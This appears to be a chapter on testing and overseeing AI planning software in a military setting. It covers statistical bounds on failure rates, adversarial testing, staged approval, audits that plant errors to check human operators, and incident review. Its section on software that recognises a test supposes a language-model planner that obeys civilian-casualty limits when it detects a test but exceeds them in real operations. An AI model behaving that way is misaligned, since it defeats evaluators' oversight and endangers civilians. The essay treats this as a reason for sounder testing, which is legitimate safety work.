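Suppose software has a probability p of producing a disastrous plan in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no disastrous plans is (1 − p)^n. If p is high enough to make this chance less than 5%, a clean result would be surprising, so testers who get one can rule out such values with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper limit p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

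After 60 trials without a disaster, testers can therefore say that the rate is below about 5%. After 300 they can say it is below about 1%, and after about 3,000, below 1 in 1,000. If one disaster occurs, that last claim takes about 4,750 trials. A planner that causes a disaster once in 2,000 trials on average is within the 1 in 1,000 limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without one.

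Showing that software plans better than people is much easier than measuring how often it causes a disaster. A few dozen plans from each side would be enough to reveal a gap as wide as the one in DASH 3, 97% against 48%. An army could therefore have excellent evidence that its software is more competent than its staff, but almost no evidence about how often the software causes a disaster.

A brigade that practised ten river crossings a year would need 300 years to complete 3,000 trials, so most tests of planning software have to take place in a simulator. At one plan a minute, the software could produce 3,000 plans in 50 hours. But the simulated crossings must differ substantially from one another. If testers make 100 small variations on each of 30 crossings, and failure depends mostly on the crossing, they have the equivalent of about 30 trials. A test with no failures then shows only that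 the failure rate is below about 10%.

In the UK Ministry of Defence's open letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026), the defence secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other senior leaders promised to improve planning through automation. They also promised to explore, with the UK's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". A bank of several thousand scored crossings would make this possible for one task, because testers could give every new model the same problems. They would have to keep the bank secret, or suppliers could tune their software to it. Covering "any task" would be far more ambitious, since each task needs its own problems and its own way of recognising a failure.

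### War conditions and the enemy's choice

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 600 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in towns, the limit for towns is about 0.5%, five times the overall figure. A brigade that fights only in towns should use the higher number.

Test results are less reliable when the enemy can choose some of the conditions. Suppose the software fails 20% of the time when smoke covers the far bank of a river, and never otherwise. If smoke appears in only three of 3,000 trials, there is a 51% chance that testers see no failures. They would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which would be correct for the mix of conditions they tested. An enemy who discovers the weakness could lay smoke at every crossing and raise the failure rate to 20%.

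Testers can play the enemy to look for such weaknesses first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists this adversarial testing among its guiding principles. The testing produces a list of weaknesses but no failure rate, because the testers deliberately choose the worst cases. The army can turn the list into operating limits, such as a ban on using the software in smoke. Testers need to understand the enemy and the software's sensors more than they need to plan well. An enemy with more people and a stronger motive may still find weaknesses the testers missed.

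A good test result also goes out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that accuracy can drift as adversaries adapt, so a system that tested well may fail six months into use. The supplier can update the software, but the army then has a different planner, and JSP 936 requires new tests of both old and new behaviour. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero. In wartime an army may have to choose between a thoroughly tested version that the enemy has learned to fool and a barely tested one that recognises the latest decoys. A headquarters with access to test engineers should make that choice, because a brigade commander sees too few cases to compare the versions.

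These safeguards take time, and delay is unpopular. According to the UK Defence Journal, one principle of Britain's Digital Targeting Web is that assurance, law, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". (Assurance means collecting evidence about a system and arranging it into an argument for how far people can rely on it.) The outlet also quotes a report's objection that safeguards by their nature slow things down. Both views have merit, because testing delays the day when a brigade gets the software but lets a commander accept more of its advice without checking. An army that skips the tests and accepts the advice anyway also gains speed, but it lacks the test evidence that would justify relying on the software.

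### Software that recognises a test

Using trial statistics to predict performance in war also assumes that the software behaves the same way in both. A program that classifies vehicles has no means of detecting a test, but a planner built on a large language model might detect that a scenario looks artificial and behave differently.

By late 2026, the output of some language models during tests included remarks that they might be in a test. This makes the results less reliable for predicting how the models will behave in real use.

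Tests can mislead when a model can tell them apart from real operations and behaves differently in them. Suspicion alone doesn't invalidate a test, because a model that suspects a test just as often during real operations may behave the same way in both. For example, a planner might always respect the limit on civilian deaths when it identifies a test, but exceed the limit in 2% of the operations it identifies as real. If it recognises all 3,000 trials as tests, it will pass every one, and running another 3,000 that it also recognises would not reveal the problem.

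Testers can reduce the clues that reveal a test by replaying the real message traffic of past operations, with its gaps and spelling mistakes. They can also give the model the same problem with and without signs of a test and compare the plans. This work requires specialists in evaluating AI models, and few headquarters have them. An officer using the model can't tell from one plan whether it behaves differently when tested, but can report that its behavior differs from its record.

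### Approval in stages

An army can give the software riskier tasks as evidence of its reliability builds up. At first the software might make plans from live data without anyone acting on them, which engineers call running in shadow. It could then plan exercises, later supply convoys, and eventually river crossings in open country. After 60 convoys without a serious failure, the rate of serious failures for convoys would probably be below 5%. After 300 without one, it would probably be below 1%.

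*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal written for the American military, suits this approach. It has people state explicit claims about a system and attach evidence for each one, both before and after the system enters service. The approver can then check a specific claim, such as "fewer than 1% of convoy plans fail badly", against the 300 trials.

Shadow running works well for identifying vehicles, because a later photograph often shows whether the software was right, but poorly for plans, because nobody finds out how an unused plan would have turned out. The early stages may also be too easy to show how the software will perform in later ones. Three hundred successful convoys are weak evidence about a contested river crossing, so each stage needs its own trials.

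Responsibility for a system usually passes to different people as it moves through these stages. When developers hand it to users, JSP 936 requires the receiving organisation's senior AI officer to understand and accept the risk. The brigade commander should be able to keep the system at an earlier stage than the army allows, for instance if the staff have not yet trained with the software.

### Testing the overseers with planted errors

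The same statistics can measure how well people check the software. Airports already do this with X-ray screeners. A computer inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the picture of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test. An army could insert wrong recommendations among the software's real ones and count how many the operator rejects.

An auditor who plants an error in a plan, such as moving a bridge to the wrong side of a village, knows the plan is wrong without having to be more competent than the software or the operator. But an audit needs many cases. If an operator catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of catching errors is about 45% to 74%. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%.

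Auditors must also measure false alarms, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose they add 200 recommendations they know are right, and the operator rejects 20. The false alarm rate is then probably between 6% and 15%. Combining the extremes of this range with those of the hit rate's range gives a ratio of hits to false alarms between 3 and 12. By the veto formula for yes-or-no questions, this operator's vetoes improve accuracy only if the software's accuracy is below a threshold somewhere between 75% and 92%. The audit is too small to determine the threshold precisely, but it does show that the operator should not have a free veto over software that is right 95% of the time, unless one kind of error is much worse than the other.

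These audits can test operators only on errors that people know how to plant. Suppose operators catch 90% of arithmetic mistakes but only 30% of those caused by outdated reports. An audit with equal numbers of each would give a hit rate of 60%. If nine out of ten of the software's real mistakes come from outdated reports and the rest are arithmetic, the operators actually catch 36%. Auditors can do better by reusing mistakes the software has made, though they can use only the ones that somebody eventually found.

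Planted errors are also more dangerous in a headquarters than in an airport. If an operator accepts a false target and the system fails to withdraw it, people may die. The army should therefore run these audits in exercises or on past operations. However, operators will often realise they are in an exercise and check more carefully than usual, as a language model may behave better when it recognises a test.

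The results help a commander decide which checks to assign to operators. If operators reliably catch wrong coordinates but not false predictions about the enemy, the commander can have them check every coordinate and can send the predictions elsewhere for review.

### Reviewing incidents and ordinary decisions

Review after the fact is the one form of oversight in which people may know more than the software did. By then the brigade has new photographs, captured documents and reports from the soldiers who crossed. A clerk can see that a building listed as a barracks in the target list was a school. The changes to Maven after the strike in Minab show that a review can improve the software for every later user, although too late for the victims of the first mistake.

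For some tasks, reviewers can simply count mistakes. If the software misidentifies 5% of vehicles, as expected, the chance of 12 or more mistakes in 100 randomly chosen cases is less than 1 in 200. A unit that finds 12 therefore has good reason to stop using the software and report the result. Counting requires no skill in planning or programming, but somebody has to establish what each vehicle really was.

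Reviewers who study only disasters will misjudge plans, because a plan's outcome doesn't always reflect its quality. They will also miss the good plans that officers rejected. A better review would have people who had no part in approving the software examine random samples of accepted and rejected recommendations, including those that caused no trouble.

The Ministry's 2025 report recommends placing responsible-AI officers in individual units to report incidents and pass on new guidance, much as safety officers do. They would need to know the software's operating limits, keep good records, and have enough independence to report their own commander. The commander is responsible for preserving the evidence and deciding whether to suspend the software while others investigate.

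Reviewers also have to know that AI was involved. JSP 936 requires documents and images made with AI to be identified as such, which might have alerted officers to the false report about the Chinese ship. But a freedom of information request showed that the Ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The headquarters software used for battle plans may keep better logs. If it doesn't, an inquiry into the river crossing might have to rely on the major's memory of which parts of the plan the software wrote.
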